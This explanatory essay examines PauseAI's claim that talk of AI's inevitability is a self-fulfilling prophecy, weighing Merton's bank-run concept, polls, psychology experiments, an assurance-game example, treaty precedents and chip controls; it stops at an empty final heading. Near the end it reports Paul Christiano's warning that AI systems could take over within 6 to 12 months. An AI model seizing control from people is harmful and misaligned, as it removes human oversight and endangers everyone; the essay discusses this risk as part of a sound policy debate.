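# PauseAI's argument that AI inevitability talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy

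## What PauseAI claims and who has made the claim

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until somebody knows how to build them safely. Its members fear that such systems could cause catastrophes as severe as human extinction. A common reply, the inevitability claim, is that trying to halt AI is futile because some company or country will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does. Fatalism means accepting this claim and therefore doing nothing. PauseAI answers that the claim helps to make itself true. If enough people believe that nobody can stop AI, few will try, and AI will go ahead partly for that reason.

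### Two organisations and one demand

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold to do it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies did not pause.

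The letter also prompted Holly Elmore to found PauseAI US. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore recalls seeing, after the letter, an approach "that wasn't being tried": educating the public and elected officials, and organising local groups to lobby for a treaty. The institute has since given money to PauseAI, and its *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 for Elmore's group.

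Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI. By February 2026 he chaired its board and Maxime Fournes was chief executive. In mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Fournes described much the same arrangement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and reported that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 while organising in more than 15 countries. Elmore was still executive director of PauseAI US in April 2026, when Goldman (2026) covered both groups' critics and defenders in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

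The separation between PauseAI and PauseAI US is a little unclear from outside. PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, and an older staff page listed Elmore as the leader of PauseAI's protest team. But da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, so a statement by one group does not automatically commit the other.

Both mainly demand a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more powerful frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). In its *FAQ*, PauseAI denies wanting to ban AI in general and says almost all existing systems and most future ones would stay legal. The pause would last until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. Meindertsma told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause "buys us time" to think.

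PauseAI does not expect any company or country to stop alone, because each has too much to gain from being first. It therefore calls for an international treaty, and da Rui and Fournes propose that the treaty include verification and a standing body to enforce it. PauseAI US also asks for a global treaty, along with safeguards in federal and state law. The demand has not changed much since 2023. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that in November 2026 the French branch, Pause IA, called a march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The marchers again demanded a treaty.

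### What a self-fulfilling prophecy is

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In everyday use, the phrase means a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. Merton's definition is stricter because it requires the prophecy to start out as a false account of the situation. The false account leads people to behave in a new way, which makes it true.

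Merton's example is a bank run. The bank's assets are worth more than it owes, but much of its money is in loans and investments that it cannot quickly turn into cash. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their savings, which gives others more reason to do the same. The bank runs out of cash and fails. Merton warned that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof of having been right from the start.

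The word "false" matters for PauseAI because its argument requires showing that AI was stoppable to begin with. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been a correct forecast, and the run would have changed little besides the date of the failure. Similarly, if no amount of effort could ever have stopped advanced AI, then fatalists are right and their inaction makes no difference. The fact that development has continued cannot settle whether AI was stoppable, since it would have continued either way.

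PauseAI's texts mostly leave out a second difference from the bank. Merton's depositors destroy the bank themselves by withdrawing their money, but AI is built by companies seeking money and advantage, not by members of the public who despair of stopping it. Public fatalism can at most contribute by removing an obstacle for those companies, and the size of that contribution depends on how big the obstacle would have been.

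### How the argument developed

Meindertsma's early case for a pause did not use the self-fulfilling prophecy argument. In mid-2023 he published an article with Otto Barten, who sits on PauseAI's board and directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks. They knew that some readers would call a pause unrealistic, and they listed the likely reasons: nobody halts technological progress over a speculative scenario, market forces are too strong, and hostile countries never coordinate. They replied that people had barely begun to grasp the danger, and that once they did, measures that looked unrealistic could quickly gain support. On this account, the obstacle is ignorance, and people will come to understand the danger as AI grows more capable. They ended by predicting that a pause would come "sooner than we think".

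PauseAI makes this argument in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, an unsigned and undated page. It probably dates from about 2024, since it places a 2005 declaration "almost 20 years" in the past. Most of the page argues that a pause could work, citing past treaties and the concentrated supply of AI chips. Near the end, it grants that pessimism is understandable but objects to overconfidence in "our powerlessness", which it says can only "act as a self-fulfilling prophecy".

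This claim is fairly modest. The writer reasons that the future is hard to predict, so nobody is entitled to be that sure of failure, and that being sure of it makes failure more likely. The page ends with a different argument, drawn from decision theory, that readers who think a pause is improbable should join anyway unless they doubt the biggest risks or have a better plan. That advice could be sound even if the prophecy argument failed, because a small chance of averting a catastrophe may be worth working for whether or not pessimism makes it smaller.

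In its FAQ answer on whether a pause is possible, PauseAI writes that "AGI is not inevitable." AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. PauseAI argues that building it takes hordes of very expensive engineers, an unrestricted supply chain for extremely complex hardware, and a public that allows the companies to gamble with everyone's future. A government could restrict the engineers and hardware. Fatalism could secure the public's permission, since people who think resistance is pointless give it by default. But PauseAI does not argue in the FAQ that belief in inevitability brings AGI about.

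PauseAI attributes the inevitability claim to OpenAI. In PauseAI's paraphrase, OpenAI's strategy is that a pause is impossible, so OpenAI must reach superintelligence first. An executive who reasons this way is much more like the depositors in Merton's bank-run example than a despairing citizen is, because the executive's belief leads directly to building the technology.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* addresses fatalism in a list of tips for volunteers on how to talk to people. It says that hearing about the dangers of AI fills many people with dread, which stops them from acting. It adds that "Fatalism is comfortable", because a person without hope has no duty to work for a good outcome, so volunteers should stress that the case is not lost. The passage comes from a preview build of the PauseAI website, a test copy that developers make before publishing changes. The stored copy dates from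 2025, but the text is probably from 2024, since a higher-numbered build already existed in October 2024.

On the same page, PauseAI gives four reasons why the world has no pause yet: race dynamics (companies and states feel pressure to continue because they expect rivals to), the invisibility of the risks, a lack of urgency, and a human psychology that makes extreme danger hard to take in. Fatalism is not among them. At this stage, then, PauseAI treated fatalism as a problem of tone that volunteers should watch for in conversation. By May 2026 PauseAI had removed the passage on fatalism from its *Theory of Change*, perhaps moving it to the separate page on communication strategy that the newer version links to. The newer version still did not list fatalism among the reasons for the lack of a pause.

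In a mid-2026 essay addressed to the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates who work on preventing AI catastrophes), da Rui and Fournes name three things that keep the race to build superintelligence going. The first is that political leaders and the public mostly do not know that companies are trying to build it. The second is that the companies underestimate how hard it is to make such systems safe, or are reckless about it. The third is "a widespread fatalism" that stops people from acting, which da Rui and Fournes call "a powerful self-fulfilling prophecy". If enough people believe that nobody can stop the race, they write, "that very inevitability becomes real". They respond to the objection that a pause is unachievable by saying that this conviction is "itself a major reason no one tries".

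Da Rui and Fournes also apply the idea to rivalry between states, calling the race narrative "partly a self-fulfilling story". They argue that when American hawks say the United States must race because China will, China has reason to respond defensively, which makes the hawks' story truer than it was. This belief works by making governments build faster, while the discouraged citizen's belief works by making that person stay at home, so evidence for one effect would not be evidence for the other.

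The essay is also fairly open about how much fatalism doesn't explain. Many people have never heard of the danger, so they have no belief in inevitability to correct. Some companies and governments understand the danger and are willing to gamble, and da Rui and Fournes want a treaty to bind them because persuasion will not. Even their opening example, a member of the European Parliament, is not a fatalist. She accepts the case about AI risk but does nothing because none of her voters has asked her to. More letters from voters might change her mind, but it isn't obvious that more hope would.

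The explicit wording comes mostly from unsigned pages on PauseAI's website and from da Rui and Fournes, who speak for the organisation. Web searches turn up no signed essay or post in which Meindertsma or Elmore uses "inevitable" or "self-fulfilling" to make the point. Both have views on why people give up, and they may well have made the argument in their long interviews, but it is safer to attribute it to PauseAI than to either of them.

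Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, also argues that people who accept the language of inevitability adjust their behaviour to it and so help bring the prophecy about. If events then seem to confirm the prophecy, Tang takes this as proof that it was self-fulfilling, not that it was accurate. This is very close to Merton's warning about the ruined bank. Tang's examples come from Taiwan, which built a leading chip industry after many people had thought it impossible, and which came through the first wave of the pandemic despite predictions that it would not. These are good examples of confident forecasts failing, but they are weaker support for the claim that believing a forecast can bring it about, because neither forecast came true.

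### The argument in four steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many people believe that nobody can stop AI.
2. That belief keeps them from acting.
3. If enough people acted, they could bring about a pause.
4. So the belief helps to cause what it predicts.

Merton's condition comes in at premise 3. Da Rui and Fournes do not think that a pause is available now. They list five things that would have to be in place first, including a visible public mandate and political will in several major powers, and they say that cooperation still has to be made a way out of the race. So the inevitability claim could describe present politics fairly well and still be false in the sense that matters to the argument, that AI will arrive *whatever anyone does*. PauseAI has to show that effort could create the missing conditions.

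The conclusion also follows only if the people whom the belief holds back are numerous or powerful enough to change the outcome. Suppose a pause would take ten million active supporters, and fatalism is holding back ten thousand. The first three statements could all be true, yet persuading every fatalist would not bring about a pause. Da Rui and Fournes call fatalism widespread but cite no survey at that point. The first things to check are how common it is and whether it is what keeps people from acting, before the harder question of whether a pause could work.

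## How believing AI is unstoppable could keep people from acting

Different groups respond differently to the belief that nobody can stop AI. A voter might stop thinking about the subject, while the head of an AI company might build faster. PauseAI's leaders have described how the belief could affect the public, politicians, AI safety researchers and developers. They speak mostly from their own experience of trying to persuade these people, and their accounts support the argument better for some groups than for others.

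### The public, and the politicians who don't hear from it

Meindertsma thinks that powerlessness leads people to deny the danger. In a 2024 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, he describes how people react to hearing that AI might kill everyone. Some call it science fiction, some would rather not think about it, and some say it wouldn't matter because we'd all be dead. The host, Spencer Greenberg, compares this with learning that a clothes shop relies on child labour. Many shoppers will rationalise it, he says, but they can at least shop elsewhere, whereas most people have no idea what they could do about AI. Meindertsma agrees, and PauseAI therefore tries to pair the bad news with something to do, such as writing to a representative, in the hope that people will find the news easier to believe.

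Meindertsma and Ivanov discuss the same idea at more length in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. (Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety.) Meindertsma suggests that people accept a new idea easily if it fits what they already think. The idea that AI threatens their lives fits badly, partly because it implies that they ought to do something, and most people are not lobbyists, politicians or researchers. They feel powerless, so they resist the idea. Knowing that a pause is possible makes the threat easier to accept.

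If this is right, a survey asking whether AI can be stopped would miss some of the people held back by feeling powerless, because they would say they weren't worried.

But Meindertsma is mostly describing the feeling that *I* can't do anything, while the inevitability claim is that *nobody* can. A voter can think a treaty is possible and still reasonably doubt that one more letter will bring it about. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* conflates the two, comparing the feeling to a cancer diagnosis and adding that the problem is too big and "you are too small". This comes near the end of a long list of barriers, including fear of ridicule, the expectation that life will go on as normal, and a poor feel for large numbers. The article cites no study showing that feeling powerless leads to inaction.

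Not everyone who thinks the odds are poor gives up. Ivanov compares working on AI risk to living in a burning house, where putting the fire out is hard but watching YouTube instead would be crazy.

Politicians have a different problem, which is a lack of public support. Da Rui and Fournes invented the member of the European Parliament in their opening story, but they had Saskia Bricmont in mind. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Bricmont agreed with the group's position but, like the invented member, lacked a constituency for it, and she asked for more public support. In a comment under the essay, a volunteer who helped found PauseAI's Australian branch recalls a similar meeting, at which a politician's staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe because Australians had appeared so worried in surveys, but later concluded that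 people can be concerned about AI without contacting a politician.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, adds that politicians have reason to avoid being early and wrong, even on a measure they think could work. Fund managers have a similar incentive, because they keep their clients if they lose money along with the whole market but not if they lose it alone.

Fatalism could still matter one step earlier, if voters don't write to politicians because they think it's hopeless. Politicians would then hear nothing and do nothing, and voters would take this as confirmation. That would be quite close to Merton's bank run, but voters may have a simpler reason for not writing. Greenberg suggests that people think about health care and their children's education rather than AI, and Meindertsma replies that this is probably right. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI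 than their prophets* similarly says that AI is not a prominent issue for people, though they feel strongly about it. A voter who rarely thinks about AI may never have formed a view on whether anyone can stop it.

### Colleagues who thought a pause was impossible

The AI safety community is a better example for PauseAI's argument. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore describes how people in the field, including safety staff at AI companies, reacted to the 2023 letter. Some hated the idea of a pause. Others said they would obviously do it if they could, but "just thought it was impossible".

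This pessimism discouraged people from talking to the public. Elmore says that anyone who had been in the field for long would have warned that you would lose all your credibility by doing so. The remaining options were technical research and trying to influence the people building AI. Elmore thinks the warning was once correct. But polls taken after the Future of Life Institute published its letter showed that most Americans favoured regulating AI, and even questions about a six-month pause got largely positive answers. Elmore believes the institute would never have published the letter if it had listened to the community.

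These colleagues held the discouraging belief that the public wouldn't listen to a warning about AI, and they acted on it. By 2023 the belief was wrong, but they had little chance of finding out because they would have had to talk to the public to learn this. This fits the first half of PauseAI's argument well. It doesn't show that they were also wrong about whether anyone could stop AI, since the companies carried on even though the public listened.

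Elmore also complains about how quickly people produce objections. When the interviewer mentions the worry that it is already too late to contain AI, because anyone can download and improve open models, Elmore calls this sort of reply "cheems mindset", slang for deciding that something can't be done before checking. (The automatic transcript has "teams", but Elmore goes on to mention a Shiba Inu, the dog in the meme behind the phrase.) Elmore thinks AI safety researchers reacted this way because they were used to having little power, so they seldom asked what a government could do by simply outlawing something.

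Elmore acknowledges that people had other motives for opposing a pause. Many colleagues disliked advocacy and government solutions in general. More than one opposed a pause because they were afraid of dying before AGI could cure death. Safety staff at the companies had high pay, enjoyable work and the admiration of their friends. Some of these people may have called a pause impossible because they didn't want one, and convincing them that it could happen might have made them oppose it harder.

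*On Inevitability* (2026) argues that the belief also changes what safety researchers work on. If AI took every job and the state paid everyone an income, for example, the state would no longer need its citizens' labour and would have little reason to keep paying them. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted answer that we'll need better laws and institutions. The essay argues that no institution could withstand that pressure, and that the obvious answer is not to build superintelligence, an option these researchers never consider. It concedes that looking for a narrow path to a good outcome is probably rational for someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming. But fatalism could be diverting effort from a pause.

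### Developers, and a game for two

Meindertsma's example of a fatalistic developer is Elon Musk. According to Meindertsma on Clearer Thinking, Musk has said he would definitely press a button to pause AI if he had one, but since he doesn't, he started another AI company and made the race a little more intense. Meindertsma suspects that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reason that somebody will build it, so it had better be them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe similar reasoning on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they report that some people at AI labs call a race to the bottom inevitable and conclude that they might as well join in and have fun.

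A made-up example shows when such beliefs matter. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers represent how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. A can expect 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pausing is better only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

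If both developers put the chance that the other will pause at 50%, pausing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race and get 2 each. Each sees the other racing and feels vindicated, though their own pessimism led them both to race. If they had both put the chance at 80%, pausing would have been worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they would have paused and got 4 each. Only their expectations differ between the two cases. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it is confident enough that the others will.

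If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 rather than 4 if B pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. A will therefore race even if it is confident that B will pause, so the developers' fatalism about each other doesn't affect the outcome.

Both developers would press Musk's button in either game, because it would stop everyone and they both prefer 4 to 2. The button therefore doesn't show which game he is in. Without it, developers in the prisoner's dilemma would both race, however much they trusted each other. The story is equally consistent with Musk's pessimism having caused him to start the company and with it having made no difference.

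Governments can change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by penalizing racing. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side pauses lowers the 5 to 3 and restores the first game, where confidence matters again. If the penalty applied to *all* racing, two racers would get 0 each, so pausing would never be the worse choice and the developers' opinions of each other would hardly matter. But somebody has to get the penalty enacted, and few people will work for one they think no government will ever impose. The outcome then depends on the beliefs of voters and officials, who aren't players in the game.

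PauseAI's own people give some reason to doubt that real developers are in the first game. Meindertsma attributes the companies' hurry to release models mostly to "market pressure and capitalism". Elmore thinks even a company with no rivals would have plenty of incentive to rush ahead, in which case expectations about rivals can't be what drives it.

### What surveys and experiments show

Most Americans want AI to slow down. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A Fox News poll of voters a month earlier found 59% and 6%, as reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like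 China, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) includes an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI down.

People can want AI to develop more slowly without wanting it to stop. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while about half disagreed. Some 61% supported research involving AI.

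More importantly, these figures measure what people want, while PauseAI's first premise is about what they think is *possible*. Pollsters rarely seem to ask about that. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as seeing AI's expansion as all but inevitable, but its evidence is that 63% expect to use AI tools more in future. People can expect that without thinking AI's expansion is impossible to stop. Another question in the Fox News poll that RealClearPolling reported is slightly more relevant. Only 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 39% in 2023. Doubt is widespread, but it concerns one government's competence, and three points is a small change over three years.

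A large majority wants slower AI development, but few of them do anything about it. Fatalism could explain this, but they may also focus more on other issues or not know whom to write to.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell one group that AI is unstoppable and another that it isn't, then count how many people in each group write to a representative. PauseAI cites no such experiment about AI in its texts, and the nearest evidence concerns other topics.

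Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, gave some participants a text arguing that individual actions make no real difference to climate change. These participants reported weaker intentions to save energy, and in a follow-up experiment they reported using more energy a week later. This is fairly direct evidence that telling people their efforts are futile makes them try less. However, it concerns private habits such as turning down the heating, which are quite different from joining a campaign.

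In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that election forecasts giving a candidate's probability of winning made people more certain of the result. In a game played for small sums of money, a lopsided forecast also made players less willing to pay to vote.

Not all pessimism discourages action. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) found that those who believed humans can't affect climate change were less willing to act politically, while those who worried that people won't do enough were more willing. The study is correlational, so people who were already active may have started to worry because they noticed how few others were. Still, it suggests that PauseAI should be concerned mainly about people who think a pause is impossible, rather than supporters who think it is unlikely.

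Da Rui and Fournes themselves cite a study that suggests belief is not the main obstacle. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared volunteers who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964, with applicants who withdrew. All of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, rather than in the strength of their conviction. McAdam compared how strongly people believed in the campaign, not how likely they thought it was to succeed, so fatalism may still matter. But if AI is similar, persuading people that it can be stopped will often achieve little unless a friend also asks them to join.

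### Discouraging forecasts can be right

Incentives are the obvious alternative to PauseAI's explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an OpenAI researcher who understands the danger might reason that OpenAI or Google will destroy the world anyway, while joining brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps power and fame for being on the winning team. They think this sort of explanation is somewhat overdone. It is also partly fatalistic, because it assumes that staying away would not prevent the disaster. A researcher who thought that staying away might save the world would have to weigh that against the salary, and many people would find the choice easy. Incentives and fatalism can therefore work together, though the incentives look strong enough to keep the companies going even if the whole public became hopeful.

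A forecast can also change what people do and still be accurate. If Merton's bank had really been insolvent, the rumour would have been true and depositors would still have rushed to withdraw their money. So even if an experiment proved that inevitability talk reduces activism, the talk could still be true.

PauseAI's best reply is that predictions about what people will do are unusual, because the people who hear them can affect whether they come true. *On Inevitability* contrasts human action with the sunrise, which will happen whatever anybody thinks. It also objects that "inevitable" has no date attached. Almost anything will happen given a million years, it argues, but people go from that to claiming that superintelligence must arrive within ten. This objection addresses whether the claim is true, and it puts the burden on fatalists to say by when superintelligence will arrive and why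 nothing could delay it.

In *Prophecy* (2026), a University of Oxford interview about her book of the same name, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that public predictions are usually "power plays in disguise". An executive who announces that everyone will use AI for everything tomorrow has AI to sell. Listeners take the announcement for a fact and buy the product, which makes the prediction come true. Véliz borrows an example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt: if a murderer predicts that the victim will be dead tomorrow, people should rescue the victim instead of debating the murderer.

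This fits developers who call AI unstoppable while building it, since they can help make their own forecast come true and profit when it does. It fits Elmore's colleagues much less well, because those who wanted a pause but thought it impossible had nothing obvious to gain from saying so. A forecaster with an interest in the outcome can still be right, as Arendt's murderer would be if nobody rescued the victim.

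Véliz also considers forecasts of human extinction from AI extremely speculative, and says people use them to override objections to dangerous policies such as total surveillance. PauseAI, like the companies, makes a prediction in order to change what people do, in its case a frightening one, so anyone who dismisses the companies' forecasts on Véliz's grounds would have to be just as suspicious of PauseAI's.

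## Whether a pause could work if enough people tried

PauseAI's argument depends on premise 3, that people could bring about a pause if enough of them acted. PauseAI's evidence is that countries have banned dangerous things before and that very few companies can make the chips frontier AI needs.

### A ban that worked and one that didn't

PauseAI's feasibility page lists eight agreements and institutions as precedents. The strongest is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in fridges and aerosol cans. PauseAI credits it with cutting emissions of such substances by more than 99% since 1986.

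The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had several advantages. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so the damage was measurable. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell the replacements. Governments agreed at first only to halve production, then tightened the limits as substitutes improved. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change.

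AI also has few producers, and a treaty could copy the trade restrictions by denying chips to countries that refuse to sign. But AI has no equivalent of the substitutes. Fridges still work with a different coolant, while a company that stops at today's models has no other product that can do what the next model would have done. The worst harms from AI also haven't happened yet, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

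The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much weaker precedent, although PauseAI counts 185 member states. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, partly because it saw little military use for them when it had nuclear ones. The convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted to in 1992. The ban failed to restrain one of its main sponsors even though the other superpower hardly wanted the weapons, and governments want advanced AI much more. Cheating on an AI treaty would be harder to hide, though, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, while a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant.

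PauseAI also points to human cloning. Some 60 countries have banned it fully or partly without a binding treaty, and nobody is known to have done it. But few companies or armies stood to gain from cloning people, as da Rui and Fournes more or less concede. They write that governments reached the cloning moratorium without a strong constituency behind it, and that AI needs one because the incentives to press on are so strong. PauseAI was less worried about opposition on its feasibility page, where it said it wasn't up against many companies that could lobby. By 2026, da Rui and Fournes were describing an industry lobby that already had significant influence over politicians.

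### How long chip controls would last

PauseAI's main proposal for enforcing a pause is compute governance, which controls AI development by tracking and restricting the chips it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture the most advanced chips, many of which Nvidia designs in California. A government that knew where the chips were could forbid training runs above a certain size and check for violations.

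PauseAI goes further in its *Theory of Change*, claiming that if any one of these companies paused, "the entire AI industry would pause". This is too strong, because developers could keep training on the chips they already have, and TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has already bought. Google also designs its own AI chips, so Nvidia's withdrawal wouldn't stop everyone. Closing a chokepoint would mainly stop the supply of computing power from growing. Governments would still have to restrict what people do with existing chips.

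Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. This objection came up in 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post summarising the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would make things better. The post describes an extreme case in which people can eventually train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or accept that AI was going to happen.

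How long a legal limit on computing would work depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system needs 100 times as much computing as the law allows for one training run. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, a legal run would be enough to train the system after just under seven years. If halving takes two years, the limit would last about thirteen. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

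Chip controls could probably delay advanced AI by years, and perhaps decades. When Astral Codex Ten restricted computing power in a forecasting tool, the predicted date for the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, moved from 2040 to 2070 at most. David Manheim, who favoured a pause to set up regulation, left the debate mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but also thinking that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, worried that a pause might go on too long, since governments have made other supposedly temporary bans permanent.

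A delay would be compatible with the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, argued that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They expect it to arrive but still think people can do plenty about it. PauseAI can accept this view because it wants a halt until AI is safe, so it only has to refute the claim that nobody can slow AI down.

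### What happens when the pause ends

Critics in the 2023 debate also argued that a pause could make AI more dangerous. If chips kept improving while nobody trained larger models, companies would rush to use the new hardware when the pause ended. AI might then advance in one big jump, leaving less chance to find problems in weaker systems first. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang.

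Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast that this objection is overblown. Data centres buy most of these chips, so manufacturers would make fewer if nobody was buying. Engineers would take other jobs, and AI companies might lose their funding. Elmore also mentioned a study by the research group AI Impacts that looked for overhangs in other technologies and didn't really find any. The interviewer asked whether algorithms would keep improving anyway, since they are useful for many things, and Elmore didn't know.

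This is a good answer for a pause of several years, but chipmakers would barely have time to adjust to a six-month pause. PauseAI also wants existing AI products to stay legal, and companies would still need chips to run them. If running models takes a large share of the chips, demand would fall less than Elmore suggests.

Elmore does conclude from the objection that a pause should start early. If developers are already close to a dangerous system, someone might reach it during the pause using existing chips and slightly better algorithms. In that case, Elmore says, a pause would be the wrong policy, at least without targeted enforcement. Some people now think developers are that close. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment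 and security were much better. If Christiano is right about the timing, then by Elmore's own reasoning a ban on large training runs would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to monitor the leading developers' smaller experiments.

### America alone, or everyone

PauseAI's texts differ on who has to stop. Its feasibility page says that banning frontier development "just in the US (and even just in California)" would achieve a pause, because China and everyone else "seem pretty far behind". The *Theory of Change* says race dynamics mean "we should not expect a local pause". Da Rui and Fournes say they are asking for a treaty, "never a unilateral pause".

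The first two statements are compatible if a ban in the United States would work but isn't going to happen. But the claim that it would work is less plausible now than when it was made. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a two-year American pause would probably erase that lead within the first year, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

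Nora Belrose raised a related objection in the 2023 debate. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that hadn't paused, and the governments of those countries to see a chance to leap ahead. Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that more countries would have nuclear weapons without international cooperation. His reply supports a treaty that both the United States and China sign, but it does little to support one that only the more cautious countries join, because that treaty would give the other countries the lead.

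Amodei shares the worry about AI risk but rejects a pause. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei opposes one because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

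Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is likely to be necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both men think the American lead is short. Amodei sees this as a reason to keep going, while Lifland sees it as a reason to get China to stop too, so a lot depends on whether China would agree.

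### China and the race story

Da Rui and Fournes argue that American talk of beating China gives China reason to race. Their evidence is mostly that China takes safety seriously. In 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety, and in 2025 China added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. Leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. As counterevidence, da Rui and Fournes mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres.

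This suggests that China might consider a treaty, but it doesn't show that American rhetoric makes China build data centres. China could want them for economic growth or military power even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race. Da Rui and Fournes would have better evidence if they had cited a Chinese decision to spend more that officials justified by pointing to American threats, or a decision to spend less after the Americans softened their tone.

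Suspicion gets in the way of an agreement. Elmore recalls that when a pause came up at a United Nations session, others accused China of trying to manipulate the rules because it was behind. When Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI, commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that it could work only if both the United States and China took part, but they also described the initiative as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position.

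The US and Chinese governments have sometimes agreed about AI. In November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. A year later, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement is binding or limits how capable AI can become. Both fall far short of a treaty to stop training frontier models, but they are evidence against the idea that China will never discuss limits.

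### What governments and companies did in 2026

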